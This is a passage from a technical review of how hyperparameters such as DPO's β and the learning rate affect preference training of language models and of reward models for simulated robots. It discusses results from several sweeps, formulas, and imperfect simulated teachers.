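A steep response matters more when the best setting changes from model to model, as it did for DPO. In this respect, DPO was more like Method A than Method B in the earlier example of sensitivity. Among the nine shared settings, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with a coefficient of 0.01 gave the best overall score on both the 0.6B and 1.7B models. On the 4B model, the same setting had a regret of 0.997, almost the worst of the nine.

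On the 4B model, the best and worst of the nine settings had the same coefficient and differed only in learning rate, which was twice as high in the worst. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so we cannot tell whether doubling the learning rate reliably causes such a sharp drop in performance or this was one unlucky run. If model size alone explained the drop, the 8B model should have done at least as badly at that same setting, but its regret there was only 0.29.

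The rankings of all nine settings show a similar pattern. A rank correlation is 1 when two models put the settings in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. On the chat benchmarks, the two smallest models agreed with each other (0.70) and so did the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between the two groups was negative. A developer who tuned on a 1.7B model before training a 14B one would have done worse than by picking settings at random. Models of similar size from different families did not reliably agree either. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B ranked the settings in largely opposite orders (−0.67), though the two smallest models agreed.

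The researchers then kept the starting models and replaced the preference data with UltraFeedback. For the 4B, 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings was now the highest learning rate (4 millionths) with the highest coefficient (0.04). With Dolci, the same models had done best with a lower learning rate and the lowest coefficient. For the two largest models, the best setting for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other.

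Training length may explain part of the difference. The UltraFeedback set has 60,000 pairs, so one pass takes about 469 updates instead of 2,031, and a shorter run may need larger steps. A shorter run doesn't explain the higher coefficient, which normally keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The datasets also differ in their questions and labeling methods, and two datasets are too few to separate these causes.

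### What to watch while tuning

In the main sweep, loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor substitute for scoring every run on eleven benchmarks, which takes a lot of compute. Choosing the run with the lowest held-out loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat and 0.50 on the static tests. On the 0.6B model, this method selected the worst setting for chat.

Kruzhilov's algebra partly explains this, because DPO losses at different values of β are not comparable. But Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates within each value of β, which avoids that problem. The rank correlation between a low loss and a good overall score still ranged from −0.67 on the smallest model to 0.67 on the largest. Putting every loss on a common scale, as Kruzhilov proposes, is therefore not enough to choose a learning rate. The share of training pairs that the policy ranks correctly was a better guide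 on the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but was useless on the larger ones. All these correlations come from only a few learning rates.

Held-out loss looked better in an earlier round of searches over a much wider range, with coefficients up to 1. There its average correlation with the static scores was 0.67, although with chat it was still only 0.16. A wide range includes settings that are poor by almost any measure, and the loss may be good enough to rule those out. (The starting models in that round also differed slightly, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.)

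The four chat benchmarks largely agreed on which settings were good. Their average rank correlation was between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for the static tests. Some disagreement among static tests is natural, since a setting that helps arithmetic need not help common sense. The chat benchmarks could also agree because they share the judge's biases, so the researchers tried a judge from another model family. On the four larger models, it ranked the nine settings almost identically to the first judge (0.90 to 0.98). On the 0.6B model the two judges disagreed (−0.27), perhaps because the answers were hard to tell apart.

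Short runs of the target model were more useful for choosing settings than full runs of a smaller related model. After 30% of training, the ranking of the settings had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85 or more on the three smaller models, 0.76 on the 8B model and 0.63 on the 14B model. On the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished best. Early rankings can still be misleading. With UltraFeedback, the chat ranking of the 1.7B runs had a correlation of 0.08 with the final ranking after 20% of training, and 0.72 soon afterwards.

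Mahadik and colleagues also simulated five ways of searching for a setting. They fitted smooth surfaces to the finished runs, which let them estimate the score at any learning rate and β in the range without new training. The baseline was random search. CQR uses completed runs to predict which untried settings are promising, ASHA starts many runs and stops the weaker ones early, and BOHB does both. CQR was the only method that clearly beat random search whichever surface the researchers used. Its average advantage was about 0.1 on a scale where random search scored around 1. On the 14B model, ASHA and BOHB had larger advantages, of 0.29 and 0.24.

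The larger budget in this simulation equaled about sixteen full runs, roughly as many as the original grids contained. With a budget of two full runs, no method did better than random search, because the budget ran out before any of them had gathered enough information to choose good settings. The budgets exclude scoring, which took 29% of the computing time in the real experiments.

### Eight methods, each with its own search

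Most of DPO's many successors were presented as improvements on it. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether those improvements hold when every method's hyperparameters are properly tuned. They compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. For each, they planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the 3B Llama on summaries of Reddit posts, and two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. The study took 651 GPU-days.

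Two of the methods first needed a β. ORPO normally skips the separate instruction-tuning stage and trains a raw model with two terms at once:

loss = −log p(preferred) − λ × log σ(β × [log-odds(preferred) − log-odds(rejected)])

Here p is an answer's probability averaged over its tokens, and its odds are p / (1 − p). The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer, and the weight λ multiplies the preference term. The original ORPO has no β, which is the same as fixing it at 1. Some software calls λ "beta", so the two are easily confused. A related method, ASFT, scores the preferred and rejected answers in separate terms.

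Of the weights tested for the preference term (λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0), the highest did best. Dropping the fine-tuning term and giving the model a separate instruction-tuning stage first helped more. On the 8B Llama model, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ASFT gained less, going from 14.5% to 16.4%. Without the fine-tuning term, λ only multiplies the whole loss, and an optimiser like Adam cancels most of that scaling, so β is the weight that still matters.

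Tuning β then brought further gains. On the 8B Llama, ORPO rose by 3.5 points and ASFT by 8.3. On the Reddit summaries, ORPO rose by 7.0 points and ASFT by 43.4, to a win rate of about 87%. Anyone who had tested ASFT on that task only with β = 1 would have dismissed it, although tuning brought it within a few points of DPO.

After tuning, the best length-corrected AlpacaEval scores on the 8B Llama were 26.8% for DPO, 27.7% for SimPO, 28.2% for IPO and 28.3% for ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the tuned alternatives as similar to DPO or worse. SimPO, IPO and ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO on this benchmark, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so these results are not precise enough to rank the four methods. The other methods, including ASFT, scored between 20.8% and 23.2%.

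The two groups differ in how they use the scores. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. The weaker four are pointwise, meaning they push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. On the 8B Llama, the pairwise methods were ahead by 5.1 points on average, and no other way of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four gives a larger gap. On the 3B Llama, the gap was 0.5 points.

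The researchers suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity on adjusting score levels that don't affect which answer ranks higher. Adding the same amount to both scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. In a simulation with tiny networks, the gap between the two methods appeared only at medium sizes. The smallest networks did badly with either loss, and the largest did well with both.

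The search was less uniform than planned. On the Llama models, DPO and IPO were tested at three learning rates instead of four, because results had been getting worse at lower rates. SimPO was tested at only one rate on the 8B model. NCA, a pointwise method, was tested with nine values of β and four learning rates, twice as many combinations as DPO, and still scored lower, so extra tuning does not explain the advantage of pairwise methods. The word "blur" in the paper's title also slightly overstates how similar the methods are on Mistral, where SimPO scored 22.3% on the Arena-Hard benchmark and IPO 15.9%, although IPO did better on AlpacaEval.

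The sweep also shows how much DPO's best setting can vary. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and task | Best learning rate (millionths) | Best β_DPO | Learning rate / β_DPO (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 1.0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 1.0 | 0.003 | 333 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.3 | 0.005 | 60 |
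| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |

The best coefficient varied more than thirtyfold. A developer who used the popular value of 0.1 throughout would have been right once in six.

### SimPO's two parameters

In SimPO's loss, a is an answer's average log-probability per token and γ is the target margin:

loss = −log σ(β × [a(preferred) − a(rejected)] − γ)

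The ratio γ/β is the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token at which the loss assigns a 50% probability to the preferred answer winning. With a ratio of 0.5, the preferred answer's tokens must be about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on average, to reach that point. Training keeps widening the gap afterwards, but less strongly as the gap grows.

On chat data, Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the ratio of γ to β at 0.5 for the 8B Llama, the value SimPO's inventors recommend. For Mistral they varied γ, and a ratio of 0.5 worked best, with γ at the largest value they tried. The recommended ratio did not hold up on mathematics, where the best ratio was 0.8 for the 7B Qwen and 0.05 for the 14B. The best β was 20 for both Qwen models, again the top of the range.

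SimPO's values of β are much larger than DPO's, mostly because SimPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens in each answer. For two answers of 400 tokens each, averaging divides the log-probabilities by 400, so a SimPO β of 2 weights the difference in log-probability about as strongly as a DPO β of 0.005. These are the values that performed best for each method on Mistral.

### Seventeen algorithms on a coarse grid

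The broadest of the three sweeps covers reinforcement learning as well as DPO and its relatives. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues report over 3,500 training runs with seventeen algorithms, all starting from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests from Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For the summaries, the reward came from either a learned reward model or a rule that combined word overlap with a length penalty.

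Each algorithm had three parameters with three possible values. The learning rate could be 0.1, 1 or 10 millionths, the KL weight could be 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, and the third parameter depended on the algorithm. About two-thirds of the best settings that Spangher and colleagues list used the lowest learning rate. Several others used 0.5 millionths, which is not in the stated grid, so some of the search must have gone beyond it.

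They also report that the best KL weights tended to be low, and suggest that a developer can restrain the policy with either small steps or a strong KL penalty and doesn't need both. Their list of best settings only weakly supports the claim about KL weights, since the settings divide almost evenly between 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Within this sixfold range, either the weight made little difference or the best weight depended on the algorithm and task, whereas the learning rate had a fairly consistent effect.

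The best value listed for DPO's special parameter, again labelled β, was 0 on both versions of the summary task. In the ordinary DPO loss, a coefficient of 0 makes the loss constant, so the policy learns nothing. The parameter must therefore have been some additional penalty, and a developer should not copy the zero into another program.

A 7B model judged 200 pairs of answers for each algorithm. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question, beat the starting model on 75% of summaries. DPO, IPO and a simple policy-gradient method with a baseline each won 69%, and PPO won 58%. With 200 pairs, a 69% score has a margin of error of more than six points.

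The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that deserved to win every comparison would still score only 70%. Real judges make more mistakes on close pairs, so the maximum score is probably somewhat higher, but the leading algorithms were all near it and the test could not separate them. The gap between these algorithms and those that scored below 50% is more reliable. Rewards could not replace the judge's scores, because some runs earned high rewards even though the model had collapsed into repeating the same output.

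### Why β sometimes seems not to matter

These sweeps partly support Rafailov and colleagues' claim that DPO needs little tuning. On the Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned scored between 90% and 93%. On the 3B Llama with UltraFeedback, DPO's three best settings averaged 11.2%, close to its single best of 11.4%. No KL weight was clearly best in the Gemma sweep. However, the 4B Qwen model could lose all its gains from DPO.

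One reason is the range of values tested. The coefficients in the Qwen3 grids mostly spanned a factor of four, and the KL weights in the Gemma sweep a factor of six. The Llama sweep covered a factor of a hundred for DPO, and far more for ASFT on the summaries, where the best value was 0.001. Another reason is the spacing between values. The learning rates for Gemma were ten times apart, and a grid that coarse would miss a change like the one on the 4B Qwen model, where a factor of two was enough to change the outcome.

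A task that is too easy or too hard can also hide the effect of a setting. When nearly every tuned method wins nine out of ten comparisons, one setting can't look much better than another. On the 3B Llama with UltraFeedback, the task was very hard, and no method won much more than 11% of the time. The 8B model on the same data left more room for win rates to differ, and the differences between methods and between settings became visible.

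The starting model matters because DPO can only adjust what the model has already learned. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied how much instruction tuning the 8B Llama received before preference training. With 5% to 10% of the available examples, every method reached at least 95% of the score it achieved with all of them. With fewer examples, the ranking of the methods changed, and DPO and IPO, which keep a reference model, did better than the rest. The researchers did not repeat the search over β for each starting model, so the best value may also have changed.

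Noise can hide a real effect. Tuning β gained ORPO 3.5 points on AlpacaEval, where the standard error is about 0.8, but a test with 200 prompts could easily have missed that gain. Because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one, noise can also produce a false effect. None of the three studies gives a good measure of how much results vary between training runs that differ only in random seed, which we would need to judge the more surprising reversals.

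The choice of benchmark also affects which settings look best. Mahadik and colleagues found that, on the 8B Llama, AlpacaEval's ranking of the nine settings correlated negatively with the rankings from the other three chat benchmarks (−0.17 to −0.42). Gorbatovski and colleagues used AlpacaEval on the same model to choose the best learning rate at each β. Their data and judge were different, but their winning value of 0.003 may be partly due to the benchmark.

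The most important difference between these tests is probably whether the researchers retuned the learning rate. A higher learning rate and a lower β both let the policy move further during a run, so changing one can partly offset a change in the other. A sweep that finds the best learning rate for each β will therefore show a flatter curve than one that holds the rate fixed, and a reader who sees only the flatter curve may conclude that β is unimportant.

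The best settings on UltraFeedback fit this account reasonably well. Across the eight models in the Qwen3 and Llama–Mistral sweeps, the best coefficient ranged from 0.003 to 0.04 and the best learning rate from 0.3 to 4 millionths, a factor of thirteen in each case, while the ratio of the two varied by a factor of less than seven. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that quality varied with this ratio in much the same way on their 3B and 8B models. The best ratio is not constant, as the table's figures for mathematics show, but it is a better starting point for a new search than either number alone.

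### Letting the data set the weight

If the best β depends on the model and the data, training could perhaps set it automatically. Several successors of DPO try this. β-DPO, from 2024, adjusts the coefficient for each batch of pairs:

β = β₀ × [1 + α × (M − M₀)]

M is the average gap between the policy's implied rewards for the preferred and rejected answers, and M₀ is a running average of M. When the gap in a batch is unusually wide, β rises and the policy changes less. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose gap is 0.5 above the average gets a β of 0.13. The method also leaves out some pairs whose gaps are far from the average. A developer still has to choose β₀, and now also the speed of the running average, the share of pairs to leave out, and α.

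ε-DPO works on single pairs. It estimates how strongly the policy would favour the preferred answer if β were slightly higher or slightly lower, using a blend of the current policy's outputs and the reference model's. If the preference gets steadily stronger in one direction, the method moves that pair's β that way. The size of the step, ε, is a new parameter, and the starting β remains. SP2DPO instead fixes each pair's weight before training, so the developer has to choose the lowest and highest weights.

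SimPER removes the weight altogether, along with the reference model and SimPO's margin. Its loss is simply

loss = p(rejected) − p(preferred)

where p is again the probability averaged over an answer's tokens. The loss can't fall below −1, and its push on the rejected answer's log-probability is proportional to p(rejected), so it dies away as that answer becomes improbable. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing in that situation when β is small. But with no β and no reference model, the learning rate and the length of the run have to do all the work of deciding how far the policy moves, and those still need tuning.

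An experiment that tests whether any of these methods is useful has to compare it with plain DPO after a joint search over β and the learning rate, on the same model and data. Beating DPO at a fixed β of 0.1 would prove little on the 8B Llama with UltraFeedback, where the best constant β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found was about thirty times smaller. The new method's own parameters, such as α or ε, also need to stay fixed across several models and datasets, because otherwise the developer still has to tune for each one.

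## Tests in robot control and simulation

In the language-model sweeps, a fallible AI judge scored the chat answers, and none of the studies gave a good measure of how much results vary between training runs. Both problems are smaller with simulated robots. A scripted teacher can label as many pairs of attempts as the experiment needs, using a reward function that the robot never sees, called the true reward. The experimenter can then score the trained robot by the same function. The networks are small enough to train on one graphics card, so researchers can repeat each setting five or ten times.

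### Teachers that err on purpose

Early experiments used a teacher that always chose the attempt with the higher true reward. People are less reliable, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with several kinds of imperfect teacher. It has two walking tasks, for a two-legged robot (Walker) and a four-legged one (Quadruped), and two tasks for a robot arm. The teacher compares two clips of 50 steps each for walking or 25 for the arm. Its basic formula is the Bradley–Terry model with one addition:

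P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(b × (R₁ − R₂)), where R = sum over steps t of γ^(H − t) × r_t

Here r_t is the true reward at step t, H is the number of steps in the clip, and b (β in Lee and colleagues' notation) is the rationality coefficient, the inverse of the noise scale. A discount γ below 1 gives less weight to early steps. Each teacher changes one part of this formula.

| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
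|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward | b → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Stoc (random) | Draws its verdict from the formula | b = 1 |
| Myopic (short-sighted) | Picks the higher total, with late steps counting more | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistake | Gives the Oracle's verdict, reversed with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Gives no verdict if both totals are below δ_skip | δ_skip > 0 |
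| Equal (indifferent) | Records a tie if the totals differ by less than δ_equal | δ_equal > 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step counts for less than a hundredth as much as the last. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are each a tenth of the average reward the current policy earns in a clip of that length, so they rise as the robot improves. If the average is 20, Skip rejects pairs in which both clips score below 2, and Equal records a tie when the scores are within 2 of each other.

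Stoc and Mistake both produce wrong labels, but Stoc does so mostly when two clips have similar total rewards. It picks the worse clip less than 1% of the time when the totals differ by 5, and 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Mistake mislabels 10% of pairs regardless of the difference. Because b stays at 1 while the size of the rewards varies between tasks, Stoc also makes errors much more often on tasks with small rewards.

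Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, with ten runs each. Both alternate between fitting a reward model to the labels and training the policy on it. PEBBLE also has the robot explore before collecting any labels, and it reuses old experience, rescoring all of it whenever the reward model changes. It did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both algorithms did well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, and often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. Lee and colleagues did not put the short-sighted teacher in either group.

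On Quadruped, Skip and Equal gave better results than the Oracle, even though the Oracle is never wrong. The Oracle has to choose even between two clips in which the robot does about equally badly, and its label trains the reward model to give them different scores. A recorded tie pulls the two scores together, and a skipped pair doesn't affect them. A developer who allows only "first" or "second" as an answer may therefore be losing useful information.

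On Quadruped, asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain worked better than asking about random pairs, even though the Equal teacher rated more of those pairs as ties. Choosing pairs to cover as wide a range of behaviour as possible was no better than choosing at random. Asking more questions early or late in training brought no large gain over asking at a constant rate.

These tests measure robustness to bad labels after careful tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task, and PEBBLE's learning rate was five times higher on Walker than on Quadruped. Under Adkins and colleagues' definition, any benefit from this per-task tuning would count as sensitivity.

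### How many labels are enough

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) varied the number of labels directly in *Reward Learning with Trees*. Their simulated jet had to fly in formation with another aircraft (Follow), pursue one that turned at random (Chase) or approach a runway (Land). They compared neural-network reward models with reward trees, which score each moment of a flight using a short list of tests, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The standard budget was 200 flights and 1,000 labels, enough to cover about 5% of the 19,900 possible pairs of flights.

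Each reward model's score is the performance a pilot loses by training on it instead of the true reward. A score of 0 means the pilot does as well as one trained on the true reward, and 1 means it does as badly as one flying at random. The median score was 0.00 on Follow and 0.01 on Land for neural networks, and 0.12 and 0.05 for the better kind of tree.

Raising the budget above 1,000 labels or 200 flights brought little improvement, and cutting either to a quarter caused no major drop in performance. A short-sighted teacher did little harm to either kind of model, and performance fell significantly only when the teacher's error rate passed about 20%. The errors came from the Bradley–Terry formula, so they occurred mostly on pairs whose two options were close in value.

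The figure of 1,000 may not apply to other tasks. The reward models in this study received 30 measurements, such as distance and roll, which the researchers had chosen with help from aerospace engineers. These included everything the true reward used, so the models did not have to learn what to measure. The flights also lasted only 20 to 25 steps. B-Pref used budgets of 500 to 2,000 labels for the walking robots but 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm.

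Learning about movement before seeing any preference labels can reduce how many labels are needed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies the offline case, in which the robot learns from recorded movements and can't try anything new. The method first learns from unlabelled recordings which states tend to follow which actions, and trains a policy whose goal is set by a list of 50 or 100 numbers. It then uses the preference labels to find the right list and fine-tune the rest. On four Quadruped tasks, cutting the number of labelled pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

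However, labels could not make up for missing recordings. In one task, a point had to reach a corner of a maze, and the recordings were concentrated near the top left. With 2,000 labels for each goal, the method scored 927 when the goal was the top-left corner and 6 when it was the bottom-right corner.

Yang and colleagues also reversed labels at random. Performance on Quadruped declined gradually, and at a 20% error rate their method still did better than every alternative they had tested. B-Pref's algorithms often struggled at 10%. One possible reason is that PrefPPO and PEBBLE collect their own experience, so a bad reward model also makes the robot gather less useful data, whereas recorded data stay the same. But Bewley and colleagues' jets also learned from their own flights and were robust, so the simpler reward and the well-chosen measurements probably matter too.

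### The weight on the preference loss

In Yang and colleagues' method, the loss weight α sets how much the preference loss counts relative to the losses for modelling movement. They varied α by a factor of a hundred on the four Walker tasks, where the maximum score is 1,000. The averages in the last row are calculated from their results.

| Walker task | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
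| Walk | 888 | **962** | 924 |
| Stand | 971 | **980** | 978 |
| Run | 492 | **504** | 469 |
| Flip | 584 | **606** | 579 |
| Average | 734 | **763** | 738 |

Setting α ten times too high or too low lowers performance by less than 4% on average. The best of the three values is the same for all four tasks, so the sensitivity by Adkins and colleagues' measure is zero within this small grid. The choice of method mattered much more, as five earlier offline methods averaged between 233 and 254 on the same tasks. On Quadruped's walking task, though, α = 10 was noticeably too low, so the small differences on Walker don't guarantee that a low value will work elsewhere.

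The length of the clips had a larger effect than α on one task. Yang and colleagues normally used clips of 200 steps on Walker. With 100 steps, the score for Flip rose from 606 to 806 and the average from 763 to 809. They describe the method as relatively insensitive to clip length, which is fair for the averages but hides the gain of a third on Flip. At 25 steps, the score for Walk fell from 962 to 874. Clip length is easy to overlook as a tuning parameter because it belongs to the data, but it determines what the teacher can see. (The default settings had five runs and the others three.)

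### When the assumed rationality is wrong

A reward model's loss includes an assumption about how careful the teacher is. B-Pref fixes this at b = 1 for every teacher, so the benchmark also tests, unintentionally, what happens when the teacher's rationality is misjudged. The value is correct for Stoc but wrong for the Oracle, because it implies occasional mistakes and the Oracle makes none. The algorithms still did better with the Oracle, so errors in the labels evidently did more harm than a wrong assumption about how often they occur.

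In theory, when one teacher supplies all the labels with a constant noise scale, misjudging that scale only rescales the learned rewards, which may explain why the wrong assumption can be so harmless. Rescaling matters in RLHF because of the KL penalty, but a robot trained only to maximize reward has no such penalty, so its best behaviour stays the same.

The Mistake teacher breaks the assumption, and rescaling the rewards cannot fix this. Because it reverses one label in ten, the best-fitting difference in reward is log 9, about 2.2, for every pair, whether the better clip is slightly or far better. If the reward model already scores an obvious pair 10 apart, a reversed label adds a loss of 10, while a correct one adds almost nothing. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the model towards 95% confidence in each label instead of 100%. This in effect assumes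 an error rate of 5%, half the true rate. In five runs on Walker with 500 labels, the gain was marginal. They did not report results with smoothing set to the true rate. Citing Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) on irrational demonstrators, they also warn that ignoring the type of irrationality could lead to poor inferences about what a teacher wants.

Rationality matters more when a robot combines two sources of information, because it then determines which one to believe. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, propose a method called DemPref. A person first demonstrates the task, and the robot then asks the person to choose between attempts. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order is the most efficient, since demonstrations give a broad picture and comparisons settle the details. The robot keeps a probability for each possible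 set of reward weights ω, and after the demonstrations this is

P(ω | demonstrations) ∝ P(ω) × exp(b_D × total reward of the demonstrations under ω)

The rationality coefficient b_D is a tuning parameter that sets how much weight the robot should give to demonstrations. In an invented example, a passenger demonstrates how to drive, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to two theories, that the passenger wants speed or that the passenger wants a gentle ride. If the demonstration has a reward of 3 under the speed theory and 1 under the gentle-ride theory, the odds in favour of speed become e^(2 × b_D).

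| b_D | Odds for "speed" after one demonstration | Answers needed to reverse them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 22,000 to 1 | 8 |

The last column is for a passenger who wants a gentle ride and whose answers to comparisons are each four times as likely under that hypothesis. If the demonstration had been reliable, a high b_D would have let the robot skip those questions. Five similar demonstrations at b_D = 1 have the same effect as one at b_D = 5, so a value that suits a single demonstration can make the robot too slow to revise its estimate after several.

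Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Demonstrating their own driving more accurately would still not show the car how they want it to drive.

The assumed rationality can also determine which questions a robot asks. To find out how fast a car should merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, a naive robot might ask whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1. A perfectly rational passenger's answer would cut the range in half, but a real passenger can't tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is close to random. DemPref therefore looks for informative questions that the person can answer with confidence. A robot that overestimates how finely people can judge will ask too many questions they can't answer reliably.

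### Weights between objectives

Most robots have several aims, and a reward function has to say how much each one counts. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, print the true reward for the Chase task:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 × [altitude below 50])

The square bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Flying below the safe altitude for one step is penalized as much as flying 5 units too far from the other jet for all 20 steps of the flight. The researchers spent several hours adjusting such formulas until the resulting flights looked reasonable, and they consider this difficulty the main argument for learning rewards from labels.

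Labels recover reward terms with large weights more easily than those with small weights, because a term with a small weight seldom decides which of two flights is better. The best reward tree for Chase in the 2022 study had learned the altitude limit exactly but not the ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the 1,000 labels may have contained too few comparisons that depended on this distinction.

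When people write the weights by hand, the right value can change with the situation. Suppose a delivery robot is penalised 1 point for every metre it drives on a lawn and 100 points for attempting a kerb that it can't climb. It will drive across 50 metres of lawn to avoid the kerb, but if the detour is 120 metres, it will attempt the kerb. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, propose a strict priority order instead, in which the robot avoids an impassable kerb however much lawn it has to cross. They use this order to adjust the movements of an already trained policy while the robot is running. Their objectives are written formulas, so the method needs no preference labels, but a learned reward used as one of several objectives would also have to be weighted or ranked against the others.

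The method works on gradients. Let f be the cost for ignoring the user's wishes and g the cost for unsafe or impossible movement, which has priority. The planned movement changes in the direction opposite to

∇f + λ × ∇g

A weighted sum keeps λ fixed at some weight w. Jia and How recalculate it at every adjustment, making it just large enough for g to fall at a required rate φ:

λ = max((φ − ∇f · ∇g) / |∇g|², 0)

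In a one-dimensional movement with ∇g = 2, ∇f = −3 and φ = 1, the two aims conflict and the formula gives λ = 1.75. If the user's wish is twice as strong (∇f = −6), λ rises to 3.25 and g still falls at the required rate. If λ stayed fixed at 1.75, the robot would move towards the obstacle.

Jia and How compared the two approaches on a robot arm that has to carry a rod between six posts along a requested route. At one step size, they tested the fixed weight at values from 0.001 to 1,000, and it gave full success only at w = 1. The priority method, whose parameter α_b sets how quickly g must fall, gave full success at every value of α_b from 0.1 to 1,000. They then increased the step size, which strengthens the pull of the requested route.

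| Method | Success, step size 8 | Success, step size 16 | Success, step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, w = 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Fixed weight, w = 1 | **100%** | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| Fixed weight, w = 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |
| Strict priority, α_b = 0.25 | **100%** | **100%** | **75.0%** |

The fixed weight that worked best at the smallest step size lost almost half its successes at the largest step size, where a weight ten times smaller did better. The priority method needed no retuning, but its success rate also fell, to 75%, only 1.7 percentage points above that of the best fixed weight. Jia and How therefore claim no significant advantage in mean success on this task, but they do claim that their method needs less tuning and gives more repeatable results.

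Choosing the weight w by success rate alone would also have been misleading. With a very large w, the arm reached the goal about as often as it had without steering, because it had stopped following the requested route.

The priority order made a larger difference in a simulated delivery task, where some routes were seven times as long as others. This approach completed 56 of 60 deliveries on average, compared with 50 to 51 for three tuned weighted sums. It drove 2.6 metres per delivery on lawns instead of 6.3 to 6.8, but its routes were about 9 metres longer. On a set of household tasks where distances varied less, the two approaches performed about equally.

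With three objectives, the weights become harder to set. In a small test with walls, a lawn and path length, only five of twenty combinations of weights avoided every wall collision. Weights of 30 for the wall and 3 for the lawn worked well, but with a lawn weight of 10, 189 of 200 paths went into a wall.

### Labels from a model that looks at the robot

A scripted teacher needs a true reward, which a developer lacks when setting a robot a new task. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can sometimes replace the scripted teacher. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues give such a model a sentence describing the goal and two images from the robot's attempts. They first prompt it to describe and compare the images, then to turn that comparison into a label that picks the first image, the second, or neither if there is no clear difference. The method discards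 pairs with no clear difference and trains a reward model on the rest. The labels were more accurate when the images showed clearly different amounts of progress, so the vision-language model's errors resemble Stoc's more than Mistake's. A single image also can't show speed or smoothness, which limits the goals these labels can capture.

In PrefVLM, a later method, a vision-language model labels the pairs first, and a person labels only those where the model's labels seem uncertain. PrefVLM's developers report that this halves the human supervision needed for simulated robot-arm tasks.

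### What a scripted teacher cannot stand in for

A scripted teacher judges by the same reward that the experimenter later uses to score the robot, but people may judge by something else. Yang and colleagues examined human labels for two datasets in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, and found that 60% of the labels in one and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward. They treat this as noise, but random clicking would have contradicted the reward only about half the time. A rate of 60%, if the sample is large enough to trust, suggests that people consistently looked for something the reward function did not measure.

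Real people can be short-sighted, tired and indifferent at once, and they may change their minds as they see what the robot can do. None of the B-Pref teachers behaves like this. Stoc, Mistake and the others all start from the true reward and depart from it by a simple rule, and Lee and colleagues changed only one thing at a time.

Rankings of methods may also change when the labels come from humans. On the Walker tasks with a scripted teacher, Yang and colleagues' method scored three times as much as DPPO, an earlier offline method. With human labels, DPPO was slightly ahead on one pen dataset (76 to 70) and behind on the other (75 to 89). The tasks differ as well as the labels, so the labels may not be the only cause. The pen scores are also weak evidence about the labels, because the researchers added a loss term for this task that makes the policy imitate the recorded movements. A robot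 could earn much of its score through imitation even if it learned nothing from the labels.

Simulation also hides the effort of answering questions. A program can label 20,000 pairs almost instantly, but a person who took ten seconds over each would need about 56 hours. Bıyık and colleagues therefore account for this effort in their method, and the robot stops asking when the next question would take more effort than its expected benefit justifies.

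## Using an AI model as the judge, and how its labels compare with people's
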